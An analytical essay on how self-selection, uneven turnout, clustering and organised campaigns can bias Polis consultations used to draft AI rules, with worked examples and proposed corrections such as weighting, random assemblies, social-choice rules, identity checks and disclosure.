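In this invented example, people fall into two camps over the statement "The AI should refuse to discuss elections". 95% of camp A and 30% of camp B agree with it, and everyone who takes part votes on it.

| Who takes part | Groups the software finds | Agreement in each group | GAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from A, 500 from B | A; B | 95%, 30% | 0.285 | Fails |
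| 900 from A, 100 from B | A; B | 95%, 30% | 0.285 | Fails |
| 900 from A, 100 from B | Half of A; the other half with all of B | 95%, 83% | 0.79 | Passes |
| 900 from A, nobody from B | Two halves of A | 95%, 95% | 0.90 | Passes |

These scores leave out Polis's smoothing, which would change them by less than 0.01.

Between the first and second rows, camp B shrinks from half of the participants to a tenth, but the score stays the same. This is the protection that the developers of Polis intended. The third row has the same 1,000 people and the same votes as the second, but the software has grouped camp B with 450 members of camp A. About 458 of the 550 people in that group agree with the statement, so it passes easily. Camp B's opposition has almost no more effect than if its members had not taken part.

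*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) contrasts opinion polls, which assume that the sample is a small copy of the population, with tools like Polis, which assume that a statement represents people well if participants who otherwise have little in common support it. Polis, however, measures how much people have in common only from the votes of those who took part. Group-aware consensus (GAC) therefore reduces the effect of uneven turnout between groups that the software detects, but it does not protect a group that is absent or that the software has merged into another.

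Absence can also make a statement fail. Suppose camp A has two wings of equal size, and another statement has the support of 95% of one wing, 60% of the other and 95% of camp B. If camp B stays away and the software treats the wings as separate groups, the GAC is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, and the statement fails. If camp B takes part and differs enough from camp A that the software puts both wings in one group, that group's agreement is 77.5%. The GAC is then 0.775 × 0.95 = 0.74, and the statement passes even though nobody in camp A has changed their vote.

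### Low turnout makes a group harder to detect

The first two rows of the example assume that the software finds camp B however small it is. In practice, turnout affects this too. Polis draws its map along the two directions in which participants' votes vary most. If b is camp B's share of participants and d is the distance between the average votes of the two camps, the difference between the camps adds this much to the total variance:

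variance between the camps = b × (1 − b) × d²

The value is highest when the camps are equal in size and approaches zero as one of them disappears. A small camp can still stand out if its votes are very different from everyone else's, because that difference, d, is squared. If they are not, two disputes within the larger camp may account for more of the variation and determine the map.

Suppose camp B makes up 30% of the population, so 75.5% of the population agrees with the statement about elections. The table shows what happens as camp B's members become less likely to take part than camp A's. The last column assumes that the software groups camp B with half of camp A.

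| Camp B's turnout compared with camp A's | Camp B's share of participants | b × (1 − b) | Agreement among all participants | GAC if B has its own group | GAC if the software absorbs B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30% | 0.21 | 75.5% | 0.285 | 0.62 |
| Half | 18% | 0.15 | 83.5% | 0.285 | 0.717 |
| A quarter | 10% | 0.09 | 88.7% | 0.285 | 0.79 |
| A tenth | 4% | 0.04 | 92.3% | 0.285 | 0.85 |

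If camp B turns out at half of camp A's rate, the statement fails whether or not the software identifies camp B as a separate group. At a quarter of the rate, the result depends entirely on whether it does. The difference between the camps then also contributes less than half as much variance as with equal turnout, so the software is more likely to miss it. A moderate shortage of opponents can therefore distort the result more than the GAC formula alone would imply, because it can also remove the separate group that would have kept the score down.

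This could easily happen in a consultation on AI. Most participants might work in technology and disagree about open-source models and content filters, while a few care workers object to chatbots in care homes. The map may then show the two disputes among the technologists and place the care workers according to their votes on those subjects.

### The number of groups changes the standard

Every additional group adds another number below 1 to the multiplication, so a fixed cut-off becomes harder to reach:

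| Number of groups | Agreement needed in each group for a GAC of 0.723 | GAC if every group agrees at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 89.8% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 92.2% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 93.7% | 0.59 |

A statement with 90% support everywhere would pass with two or three groups and fail with four or five.

The absence of a whole group can thus make it easier for every statement to pass, including statements unrelated to that group's concerns. Suppose 95% of the members in each of two groups agree with a statement. If a third group had taken part, at least 80% of its members would have had to agree for the statement to reach 0.723. A statement that only just passed with two groups would have failed with a third unless nearly everyone in the third group agreed.

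In Anthropic's exercise, a third group would probably have had more effect on which statements passed than on how many. The team had decided to accept 95 ideas, so if all the scores had fallen, it would have accepted ideas with lower scores. But scores would have fallen most for statements the new group disliked. Those would have dropped down the ranking, and others would have taken their places in the constitution.

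The number of groups is uncertain. When Gelauff recalculated it from the final votes, the share of conversations with four or five groups rose from 8% to 24%. With a fixed cut-off of 0.723, this recalculation alone could have raised the agreement needed from 85% to more than 92% in some of these conversations.

vTaiwan's small vote on AI regulation shows how strict the standard can become. It had 104 participants in five groups. vTaiwan didn't use Anthropic's cut-off, but suppose that it had, and that everyone in five groups of 21 voted on a statement. With Polis's smoothing, unanimous agreement would give a GAC of only 0.80. Two people who disagreed or passed would bring it down to 0.73, and a third would push it below Anthropic's cut-off. In a conversation with two groups of 500, about 150 people could disagree and the statement would still pass.

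### Why participants agree so much

Huang and colleagues found high agreement and little polarisation in their vote on chatbot rules. They considered this especially noteworthy because the participants had diverse backgrounds, and they thought it reduced the risk that subgroups would reject the principles. But the result is reassuring only about subgroups that took part. The participants may have agreed because they were alike in some important way, or because the statements were too general for almost anyone to oppose.

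Some of the 75 principles in the resulting constitution suggest that the participants were a selected group. One is to prefer responses that are not "easily led astray from rules through tricks, such as claiming training mode". Someone who had never read about chatbots would be unlikely to think of this way of getting round their restrictions. The statement "AI should not give advice" failed, which may be another sign of selection, because the screening questions had excluded people who might find advice from a chatbot strange.

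Other principles would probably have passed with almost any participants, because hardly anyone would disagree with them. These are the principles of choosing the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". Support in The Recursive Public for involving academia, industry and civil society in regulation could have either explanation, because the idea is broad and many of the participants worked in those fields.

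High agreement is normal in Polis, whatever the subject. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. High agreement on statements about AI therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to AI. People tend to write statements that others will support, moderators remove many unclear ones, and the standard routing shows popular statements more often.

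The polarisation index used in Anthropic's exercise, which depends on the gap between agreement and disagreement, can't separate the two explanations either. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) examined a measure based on the same gap in *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*. They simulated voters who approved or rejected each candidate at random. When the chance of approval was 50%, the average gap was 0.10. At 25%, the votes were just as random, but the gap rose to 0.49 because most voters rejected most candidates, which counts as agreement under this measure. Two of the other measures they tested scored both sets of votes at 0.02.

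The same thing happens when people approve of nearly everything. If Anthropic's participants had voted at random, agreeing 87.5% of the time and disagreeing otherwise, the typical statement would have had a polarisation index of 0.25, the same as the actual median. Their actual votes were clearly not random, because GAC ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 and random votes would have produced much more similar scores. But a low index can reflect a general readiness to agree as well as shared convictions about AI.

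### Testing the two explanations

One version of the second explanation is that vague wording creates agreement because people on each side read a statement in their own way. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* tested this on vTaiwan's Uber consultation and three of the Austrian climate conversations. The paper defined a statement's ambiguity as how much raters disagreed about whether it permitted or prohibited each of a set of concrete cases. A language model played the raters. The paper measured shared support for each statement as the lower of the two opinion groups' agreement rates.

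Statements that were more ambiguous did not receive more shared support in any of the four conversations. The researchers suggest that vague proposals may not reassure either side about what would happen in practice.

They also studied statements that an AI system had written for small discussion groups in Britain, whose members rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral. Polis would hide part of this change because it records slight and strong agreement as the same vote. An AI rule could therefore keep most of its score when made vaguer, even if far fewer people strongly agreed with it.

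This evidence is weaker than a test with human raters on AI rules would be. The simulated ambiguity scores correlated only 0.48 with human raters' scores, and the researchers could check this only on 20 policies about speech at American universities. The analysis also can't show whether ambiguity caused any difference in support.

A statement can also be hard to oppose without being ambiguous. The principle against endorsing "torture, slavery, or cruelty" is fairly clear, but few people would vote against it. So the study gives some reason to doubt that vagueness wins support, but it doesn't rule out that many statements about AI simply express values that nearly everyone holds. These values may still leave much undecided. The same paper cites research in which different interpreters of one AI constitution agreed on how to apply it only 73% of the time.

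To tell a like-minded turnout from overly general statements, a researcher would need to change the participants and the wording separately:

| Test | Result if participants are unusually alike | Result if statements are too general |
|---|---|---|
| Put the same statements to people with less interest in AI | Agreement falls | Agreement stays high |
| Ask the same participants about a specific case or a costly version of the rule | Agreement stays high | Agreement falls |

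For example, "The AI should be honest" could become "The AI should tell users that their business plan is weak, even if they only asked for encouragement". The researcher would also need to know something about each participant, such as how often they use chatbots, and compare the answers with a good national survey. Both explanations could be right, for different statements.

Huang and colleagues published their anonymised votes and the code they used to create the constitution, so a researcher could remove some participants, recalculate the groups and see which statements crossed the cut-off. This would test the effect of people staying away, whereas Blair and colleagues tested the effect of people skipping statements by hiding votes from complete ballots. Removing participants could show how much the constitution depended on a small number of voters. It could not reveal the opinions of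 people who failed the screening questions, because their votes are not in the data.

Grossi points out that studies of online deliberation have mostly focused on its democratic potential and on individual cases, and that almost none have examined which algorithms the platforms should use.

### What an organised campaign can do

Organisations can also deliberately change the turnout in an open consultation. A disability charity can legitimately ask its members to vote on AI rules, and this may be the only way to get enough of them voting for the software to detect them. But a company that sells chatbots can do the same with its customers, and the formula treats both campaigns alike.

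Suppose that a conversation has two groups of 500 people. A campaign wants either to block a statement that has 95% support in both groups or to pass one that has 80% support in both. Its members all vote the same way, and the cut-off is again 0.723. The table shows how many members it would need, without smoothing:

| Where the members end up | To block the popular statement | To pass the less popular one |
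|---|---|---|
| In a third group of their own | Any number that the software detects as a group | Impossible |
| All in one existing group | 125 | 539 |
| Divided equally between the existing groups | 118 | 336 |

Blocking a statement is much easier than passing one, because opposition from one group is enough to give it a low score. To form such a group, the opponents would have to vote alike on other statements too, and differently from everyone else. Each would also normally need to cast at least seven votes.

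A separate group can help the less popular statement in one way. If the campaign's members are so distinctive that the software puts all 1,000 other participants in a single group, the statement's GAC rises to roughly 0.80 × 1, or 0.80, and it passes. A few dozen people probably wouldn't cause this, because they would add little to the variation in the votes, but several hundred might.

Researchers have studied similar tactics on Community Notes, the system on X that publishes users' notes on misleading posts if people who usually disagree find them helpful. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters could suppress every helpful note with a particular bias once they made up about 20% of all raters. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes an attack in which accounts first use their ratings to take up different positions,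 then all support one note. This resembles dividing a campaign's members between Polis groups. Polis uses a different calculation, so these results show that such tactics are plausible but not how many people they would require.

A campaign can also submit many versions of the same proposal. Suppose a proposal would score 0.67 if everyone voted on it, and that chance differences in who sees it typically move its score up or down by 0.05. One version has about a 14% chance of reaching 0.723. With ten versions, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 79%, if the chance differences are independent. This tactic would have been harder in Anthropic's exercise, where moderators rejected duplicates and participants had to vote 30 times before writing a statement.

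Joining early gives a campaign influence over which statements other participants see. Suppose ten members join before anyone else, agree with their own proposal and pass on a rival one. If the two statements are equally far from the centre of the map, Polis's weighted routing makes the campaign's proposal 14,641 times as likely as its rival to appear next. If voting ended with those ten participants, their passes would also give the rival a very low GAC. The rival can recover if later participants support it, but few of them will see it at first. Weighted routing returned in July 2026, so new consultations on the standard software are open to this tactic again.

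Organised networks can join a consultation quickly. Aufstehen, a left-wing movement in Germany, used Polis in 2018 to ask its early supporters what it should stand for. It was the largest conversation Gelauff collected, and its 33,547 participants cast more than two million votes, 26% of them in the first 24 hours. This was not manipulation, because the supporters were the people Aufstehen wanted to hear from. But if a movement of that size joined an open consultation on AI, it could cast hundreds of thousands of votes before most other people had heard of the consultation.

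Clear evidence of manipulation in Polis is harder to find. A message that reached many people at once seems to have caused the rush of participants into vTaiwan's Uber consultation, but the message's source is unknown. Gelauff excluded two conversations from the analysis over concerns about the integrity of their votes, but did not describe what had happened. Someone who clears their browser cookies can vote again as a new participant. The exported votes can therefore show that many similar participants arrived together, but not whether they were members of a campaign, readers of the same news story or one person voting repeatedly.

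## What can correct for self-selection, and what cannot

Conveners can respond to self-selection by weighting the votes, inviting people at random, passing the results to a randomly selected assembly, or changing how the software chooses statements. Identity checks and fuller reports deal with narrower problems. None of these can recover opinions that nobody expressed, and some can make a result less accurate.

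### Weighting the votes

Weighting gives more influence to participants from groups with low turnout. Suppose 900 technology workers and 100 other people vote on a rule that would let AI companies train models on any public web page. If 80% of the technology workers and 40% of the others agree, 76% of all participants agree.

In the population, however, technology workers make up 10% and everyone else 90%. A participant's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the participants:

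technology workers: 10% ÷ 90% = 0.11

everyone else: 90% ÷ 10% = 9

Weighted support is 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 40% = 44%, so the rule no longer has a majority.

This correction makes the result much less precise, because each of the 100 other people now counts as much as 81 technology workers. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights = 1,000² ÷ (900 × 0.11² + 100 × 9²) ≈ 123

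The 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 123 answers from a simple random sample, so the margin of error rises from under three percentage points to about nine. In Polis the loss is usually greater, because people don't vote on every statement. If each participant voted on 15% of the statements, about 15 of the 100 other people would have voted on this one, and the effective sample size would be about 18.

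*The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025), a study of an Austrian citizens' assembly, warns that reweighting volunteers often requires extreme weights. The results then depend heavily on a few people and on the researchers' choice of statistical model.

Weighting also relies on the 100 participants from outside technology having views typical of the millions they represent. They might be mostly illustrators and writers who joined because they object to AI companies using their work. If 60% of all people outside technology support the rule, true support is 62%. The raw figure of 76% is then 14 points too high, while the weighted figure of 44% is 18 points too low. Weighting makes the estimate worse in this case because it multiplies the votes of an unusual minority. It cannot correct for a group with no participants at all, because there are no votes to multiply.

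A convener also needs to know who the participants are, and Polis records no demographic information unless someone asks for it. The convener can ask through statements marked as metadata, which participants vote on like any others but which the software ignores when it forms opinion groups. Gelauff gives the example "I currently own a cat". An AI consultation could begin with "I work in technology" or "I have used a chatbot this month". The convener would then need to know what share of the population would agree with each statement. A census can provide that kind of figure for age, but probably not for chatbot use.

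Weighting affects group-aware consensus (GAC) differently from a simple percentage. If the software puts the technology workers in one group and everyone else in another, the GAC is 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 with or without weights, because everyone within a group has the same weight. Weighting matters more when the software has merged the smaller camp into a larger one. Suppose it puts 450 technology workers in the first group and the other 450 in the second, together with the 100 other people:

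| | Agreement in first group | Agreement in second group | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 80% | 73% | 0.58 |
| With weights | 80% | 42% | 0.34 |

The weights restore most of the influence that the 100 people lost when the software merged them into a larger group. But this works only if the convener asked about the characteristic that sets them apart. Standard Polis doesn't apply such weights, so an analyst would have to add them after the vote.

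### Who accepts a random invitation

A random draw can reach people who would never hear about an open link. *Citizen Deliberation in Germany* examined the Bürgerrat Demokratie, a German citizens' assembly on democracy, and concluded that assemblies like this can bring more inclusive input into policymaking than self-selected participation. It also found that organisers need to balance members' attitudes as well as their demographics to represent people who feel alienated from politics.

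People invited to an assembly can still decline, so some self-selection remains. *Reconsidering Diversity*, by Talukder and Paulis, compared members of assemblies in Luxembourg, the UK and Poland with the general population. The members were more interested in politics, whatever their social background. Politically engaged people also had different opinions on the subjects under discussion, so balancing an assembly by age and class would not make its opinions match the public's.

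The Austrian study by Disslbacher and colleagues measures the difference more directly. In 2024 the heiress Marlene Engelhorn set up an assembly on the distribution of wealth and gave it €25 million to allocate. The organisers invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents, and about 1,400 registered interest. An algorithm then selected 50 members, balancing the group's resemblance to the population against a fair chance for every volunteer.

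The researchers compared these members with volunteers whom the algorithm had not selected, and both with a separate sample of 1,002 Austrian residents. The difference between members and unselected volunteers shows the effect of taking part. The difference between unselected volunteers and the population sample shows the effect of volunteering. All the measures in this table run from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Population sample | Unselected volunteers | Difference after adjustment |
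|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in political activities | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.107 |
| Knew the wealth share of the richest 1% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.050 |
| Supported wealth and inheritance taxes | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.106 |
| Felt able to influence politics | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.017 (not significant) |

The last column adjusts for age, education, income and other characteristics. Volunteers' support for the two taxes was still about 11 points higher on this scale, so most of the original 17-point gap remained. Weighting the volunteers by the same characteristics would probably also have left much of the gap.

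Six weekends of discussion did not remove the difference either. Members learned a lot about the distribution of wealth, and many came to favour the same tax-free allowance of €1 million. But their overall support for taxing wealth and inheritances was practically the same as that of the volunteers who were not selected.

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers did not select the population sample at random, so it may have had its own biases. Only 305 of the 1,374 unselected volunteers agreed to join the study, and they may have been keener than the rest. An assembly founded by a campaigner for redistribution could also attract volunteers more sympathetic to its cause than an assembly on a less partisan subject would. Still, self-selection is a risk for consultations on AI, because an invitation to discuss AI rules may appeal most to people who already want them.

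Research in the United States is more encouraging. In *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?*, Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) asked people whether they would like to deliberate, and invited some to an actual discussion with their member of Congress. The people most interested were often those less likely to take part in ordinary party politics, and they saw deliberation as a partial alternative to it.

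Both findings could be true, since someone can follow politics closely and still dislike parties. But *Evaluation Report of the Austrian ‘Klimarat’* (Praprotnik, Ingruber and colleagues, 2022) found that members of Austria's 2022 climate assembly were more likely than the public to have contacted a politician or worked in a party. Who accepts an invitation may therefore depend on the country and on what the organisers offer.

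The wording of the invitation also matters. *Representative Personalities*, by Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, reports on an experiment in which the government invited 14,999 randomly chosen Austrians in 2023 to discuss how the country should handle future crises. One version of the letter asked for ideas, another asked for experiences, and a third stressed that different views mattered, including those of people who had rarely been heard.

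Across all three versions of the letter, participants were more likely than other Austrians to believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. The third version attracted more applicants and reduced this difference, and changing a letter costs almost nothing. But the difference was in a single trait that the researchers had chosen to measure. The volunteers for the wealth assembly, by contrast, did not feel any more able than other people to influence politics, but they differed in their activity and opinions. A convener can't know in advance which trait will matter for a vote on AI.

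Attitude quotas could help if the convener knew which attitudes to balance. An AI consultation could aim for the same shares of worried, hopeful and indifferent people as a good national survey finds. But quotas don't guarantee that participants will match the population in their views on the questions under consultation. The wealth assembly closely matched the population in 35 categories, including some attitudes, yet its members supported the two taxes more than the population did.

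Getting a high acceptance rate can also be expensive. The wealth assembly paid each of its 50 members €1,200 per weekend for six weekends, or €360,000 in total, and offered childcare and interpreting. Polis takes only a few minutes, so it doesn't need such payments, but it may not get the same response rate. To find 1,000 participants, a convener would need to send about 7,000 invitations at the wealth assembly's acceptance rate, or nearly 100,000 at the reply rate for Taiwan's text messages.

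### An open vote alongside a drawn assembly

Conveners can combine an open link with a random draw. Barry's guide describes six ways to combine Polis with a citizens' assembly. Usually, a large open group supplies ideas and reactions, and a smaller, randomly drawn group weighs them and makes the recommendations. Then, even if turnout in the open vote is lopsided, the majority of its participants don't decide the outcome.

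Austria's climate assembly, the Klimarat, tried this in 2022. It grew out of a petition with more than 380,000 signatures, and parliament asked the government to set it up. Just over 80 randomly chosen people met for six weekends to recommend climate measures on energy, housing, mobility, food and land use, and production and consumption.

Paice and Rausch, in *Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public*, describe how the online part worked. Both helped to organise it. On the fourth weekend, members drafted statements to test on the public, including some they expected to be controversial. Five Polis conversations, one per subject, opened on 27 April under the title "The Climate Council asks Austria". Between 5,000 and 6,000 people took part, many in more than one conversation:

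| Conversation | Voters | Average votes per voter | New statements | Voters placed in opinion groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and land use | 3,617 | 73 | 1,452 | 82% |
| Mobility | 3,142 | 95 | 2,138 | 85% |
| Energy | 1,756 | 74 | 1,039 | 82% |
| Housing | 1,504 | 53 | 611 | 84% |
| Production and consumption | 1,118 | 55 | 522 | 81% |

The organisers accepted new statements for nine days, then kept voting open for three more days, which gave late statements a better chance of collecting votes. But most people had arrived at the start, when the tabloid *Kronen Zeitung* put the consultation on its front page. The list was also so long that, even if moderators removed half of the statements on mobility, the average voter saw less than a tenth of the rest.

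Publicity in the *Kronen Zeitung*, in conservative newspapers and through small-town mayors helped bring in people who were sceptical of climate policy. In all five conversations, Polis found a larger group that favoured stronger measures and a smaller group that doubted them. In the housing conversation, 64% of the larger group (904 members) agreed with a statement that owners should have to replace old heating systems, but 72% of the smaller group (357 members) disagreed. Support across all participants would have been at most 54%, but the smaller group's opposition would have kept the group-aware consensus (GAC) to about 0.18 at most.

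The sizes of the groups are weak evidence of opinion in Austria as a whole. The organisers collected no demographic data, and Paice and Rausch warn that people who wanted climate measures were probably more interested in taking part. Their web statistics also suggest that turnout was uneven. About 56% of the recorded users (3,500 of 6,267) were in Vienna, which has about a fifth of Austria's population.

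The random draw did not fully balance this. Praprotnik and colleagues found that, at the first meeting, 59% of the assembly's members were very worried about climate change and another 37% were rather worried. Members were more worried and more interested in politics than the public. The open group and the drawn group therefore seem to have differed from the public in the same direction, and a second group can correct the first only if the two don't share a bias.

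Many Austrians could not have joined the online vote because they did not know about the process. In the evaluators' survey at the end of the assembly, 44% of the public said they had never heard of it. Of those who had, 86% heard about it from the media.

The assembly also had little time to consider the online results. Members received a summary two days before their fifth weekend, then had just under four hours in one session for both the Polis results and detailed comments from scientists. Paice and Rausch, the two organisers, acknowledge that the members interviewed for the evaluation liked the idea of involving the public but had only criticism for the use of Polis. They had hoped for much more and describe the experience as a chance to learn.

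It is hard to tell how much Polis changed the 93 recommendations. Both groups of online participants wanted products to be repairable, and the assembly recommended making this compulsory. It also recommended lower speeds on roads, although speed limits were among the most divisive subjects online. Members had drafted many of the Polis statements, so some of the agreement between the vote and the recommendations reflects views members already held. The divisive proposals they recommended do show that they felt free to depart from the online consensus.

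For AI rules, the same arrangement would use an open vote to collect proposals from people with unusual knowledge or experience, and a group drawn by lot to decide which ones to recommend. The convener would need to give that group enough time and check whether its members were unusually worried or enthusiastic about AI.

### Choosing statements by a different rule

The convener can also change how the software uses the existing votes to select statements. Some rules from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, represent every sufficiently large minority in the result without sorting people into groups first.

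*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) begins with the simplest list Polis produces, the statements with the most support among the people who saw them. This amounts to approval voting, so one large group can fill the whole list.

Suppose 700 AI enthusiasts and 300 care workers take part, and the convener wants a list of five statements. The enthusiasts all agree with the same ten statements about lifting restrictions on chatbots. The care workers reject all ten and agree only with "Care homes should not use chatbots as companions", which the enthusiasts reject. Approval voting would fill all five places with statements the enthusiasts support.

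A rule with a guarantee called justified representation would prevent this. The threshold is the number of participants divided by the number of places, here 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200. If at least 200 people all support the same statement, the list must include something that at least one of them supports. The 300 care workers pass this threshold, so their statement gets a place. Stronger versions of the guarantee give larger groups more places.

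With the same votes, GAC would score all 11 statements close to zero, because one group rejects each of them, and would give higher scores to statements that both groups accept. It therefore produces a list of agreements rather than one that covers the main opinions, as justified representation does.

The two aims can conflict when the list will become a constitution for an AI model. A representative list might contain both "The AI should discuss elections" and "The AI should refuse to discuss elections", and someone would still have to decide what the model should do. Such a list would work better as a summary for an assembly or a developer than as a set of training instructions.

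Missing votes make representation harder to guarantee. In vTaiwan's Uber consultation, the average participant voted on only 10.57 of the 197 statements, or about 5%. Many people who hardly voted lower this average, but even active participants missed most of the statements. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* shows that a fixed plan for collecting votes would need an impractical amount of information. Its method instead uses earlier votes to choose which promising statements to show new participants, which lets it guarantee approximate representation from a small share of the possible votes.

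A convener can't get the full benefit by applying the new rule to old votes, because the software also has to collect votes differently. The method could also be less reliable in an open consultation if people who join early differ from those who join later, as they seem to have done in the Uber vote.

The guarantee covers only people who take part, so a group with no participants would get no place on a list of any length. Camp B in the earlier example made up 30% of the population but 4% of the participants, so the list would have needed at least 25 places for the rule to guarantee it one.

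Another approach is to keep opinion groups but form them more fairly. Grossi objected that Polis can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. Under one definition of fair clustering, no large block of participants should all be closer to another possible centre than to the centres of their own groups. A block must include at least a fifth of participants if there are five groups, or half if there are two. This would help a fairly large minority, but not the 10% that disappeared into a bigger group in the earlier example, unless the software created at least ten groups. The software would also have to calculate distances using the full set of votes, because a two-dimensional map may already have hidden the minority's differences.

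Grossi notes that research on choosing representative sets of statements has taken place almost entirely in academia, so there is little experience of it on working platforms. One useful test is Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample, Venkat compared three ways of summarising an online discussion:

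- Polis's existing method, which describes the opinion groups.
- A social-choice method, designed to include all the main perspectives.
- A method based on the theory of argumentation, designed to keep the statements within each perspective from contradicting one another. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) develops this kind of approach.

Participants consistently felt that the social-choice summary represented their concerns better than the Polis summary. Because participants were randomly assigned to a summary, differences between the groups' members are unlikely to explain the result. Conveners therefore have good reason to try the social-choice method when they want to report a range of opinions.

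It does not show that this method would estimate public opinion more accurately or choose better rules for AI. People can feel well represented by a list that includes one statement they like, even if most of the public rejects that statement. Venkat also says the method needs more theoretical work before it is fully ready for real consultations.

Social-choice methods can work with new statements as well as existing ones. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write statements and predict who would support them. In a trial with 100 representative US residents, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by a list of five statements. This method avoids relying on whichever statements participants happen to write, but it adds a new source of error, because its guarantee of representation depends on the model predicting people's opinions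 well enough.

### Identity checks

Gelauff describes Polis as built more for easy access than for identifying participants. Someone can vote within seconds of opening a link, but can also vote again after clearing their browser cookies.

One determined person could block a widely supported statement. In the example of a campaign in a conversation with two groups of 500, 118 opponents spread across both groups could block a statement with 95% support. Each opponent would normally have to cast seven votes to be counted, which makes 826 votes in total. One person could cast that many in about two hours at the typical pace in Gelauff's data.

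The Computational Democracy Project says it carried out a special analysis of the Klimarat conversations and certified that bots and coordinated behaviour had not biased them. Such a check is worth doing, though a crowd of identical accounts is easier to recognise than one careful person who varies their votes across several accounts.

Requiring a login makes repeat voting harder. It also lets people return on another device and lets the convener write to them when there are new statements. Gelauff recommends that conveners consider a better login option partly for this reason.

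But a login can add to self-selection. Some people won't have the right account or identity document, and others won't want a government or an AI company to know how they voted. An employee of an AI company might avoid criticising it under a traceable name. Suppose 500 supporters and 500 opponents of a rule would vote through an open link:

| | Supporters' votes | Opponents' votes | Measured support |
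|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes once | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| No login, and 50 supporters vote twice | 550 | 500 | 52% |
| Login deters 10% of supporters and 30% of opponents | 450 | 350 | 56% |

In this invented case, the login causes a larger error than the cheating it prevents. A login would be the better choice if there were more cheating, or if it deterred both sides equally. A convener could test this by recording how many people leave at the login page, although that wouldn't show their opinions.

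If the convener has a list of invitees, single-use codes are a good compromise, because each person can vote once without giving Polis their name. Codes work when people are invited at random or recruited through a survey company, but not when the consultation uses an open link that anyone can share. Neither codes nor logins can stop an organisation from asking thousands of real supporters to take part.

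### What a report should disclose

Disclosure lets readers judge how serious the bias could be, although it does not remove it. It also takes little work, since the convener already knows most of the facts. Gelauff advises conveners to decide their moderation policy beforehand and document it, and asks platforms to record their settings throughout a consultation instead of only at the end.

For a consultation on AI rules, a useful report would state at least the following:

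| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Invitations | The exact wording, where and when the convener published it, how many people received it, any paid advertising or reminders, and any screening questions |
| Dropout | How many people opened the page, voted once, voted often enough to count, and belonged to an opinion group |
| Statements | Who wrote each one, when it appeared, and how many people in each group voted on it |
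| Moderation | The rules, any changes to them during the vote, the number of rejections for each reason, and the original text of reworded statements |
| Routing | The software version and how it chose which statements to show |
| Clustering | The number and size of the groups, and whether the same statements pass when an analyst recalculates the groups from the final votes |
| Selection of results | The cut-off, when the convener chose it, and which statements fell just short |

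Dropout figures would have settled several uncertainties about earlier exercises, such as how many of the Recursive Public's 528 international members voted. Clustering information would be equally valuable, because outsiders can't recover it from the exported votes.

Some details could identify participants, especially in a small conversation, where a few characteristics are enough. A convener can protect participants by combining small categories or by letting only approved researchers see the full data. The convener can still publish the invitation, the moderation rules and the number of people who left.

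Comparing participants with people outside the consultation would be the most informative addition. Before announcing a consensus, a convener could include ten of the Polis statements, with the same wording, in a good national survey. If 95% of participants and 92% of survey respondents want labels on AI-generated content, self-selection probably matters little for that statement. If the figures for another rule are 76% and 44%, the convener should not present support for it as the public's view. The survey would have to include controversial statements as well as popular ones, because the error differs from statement to statement.
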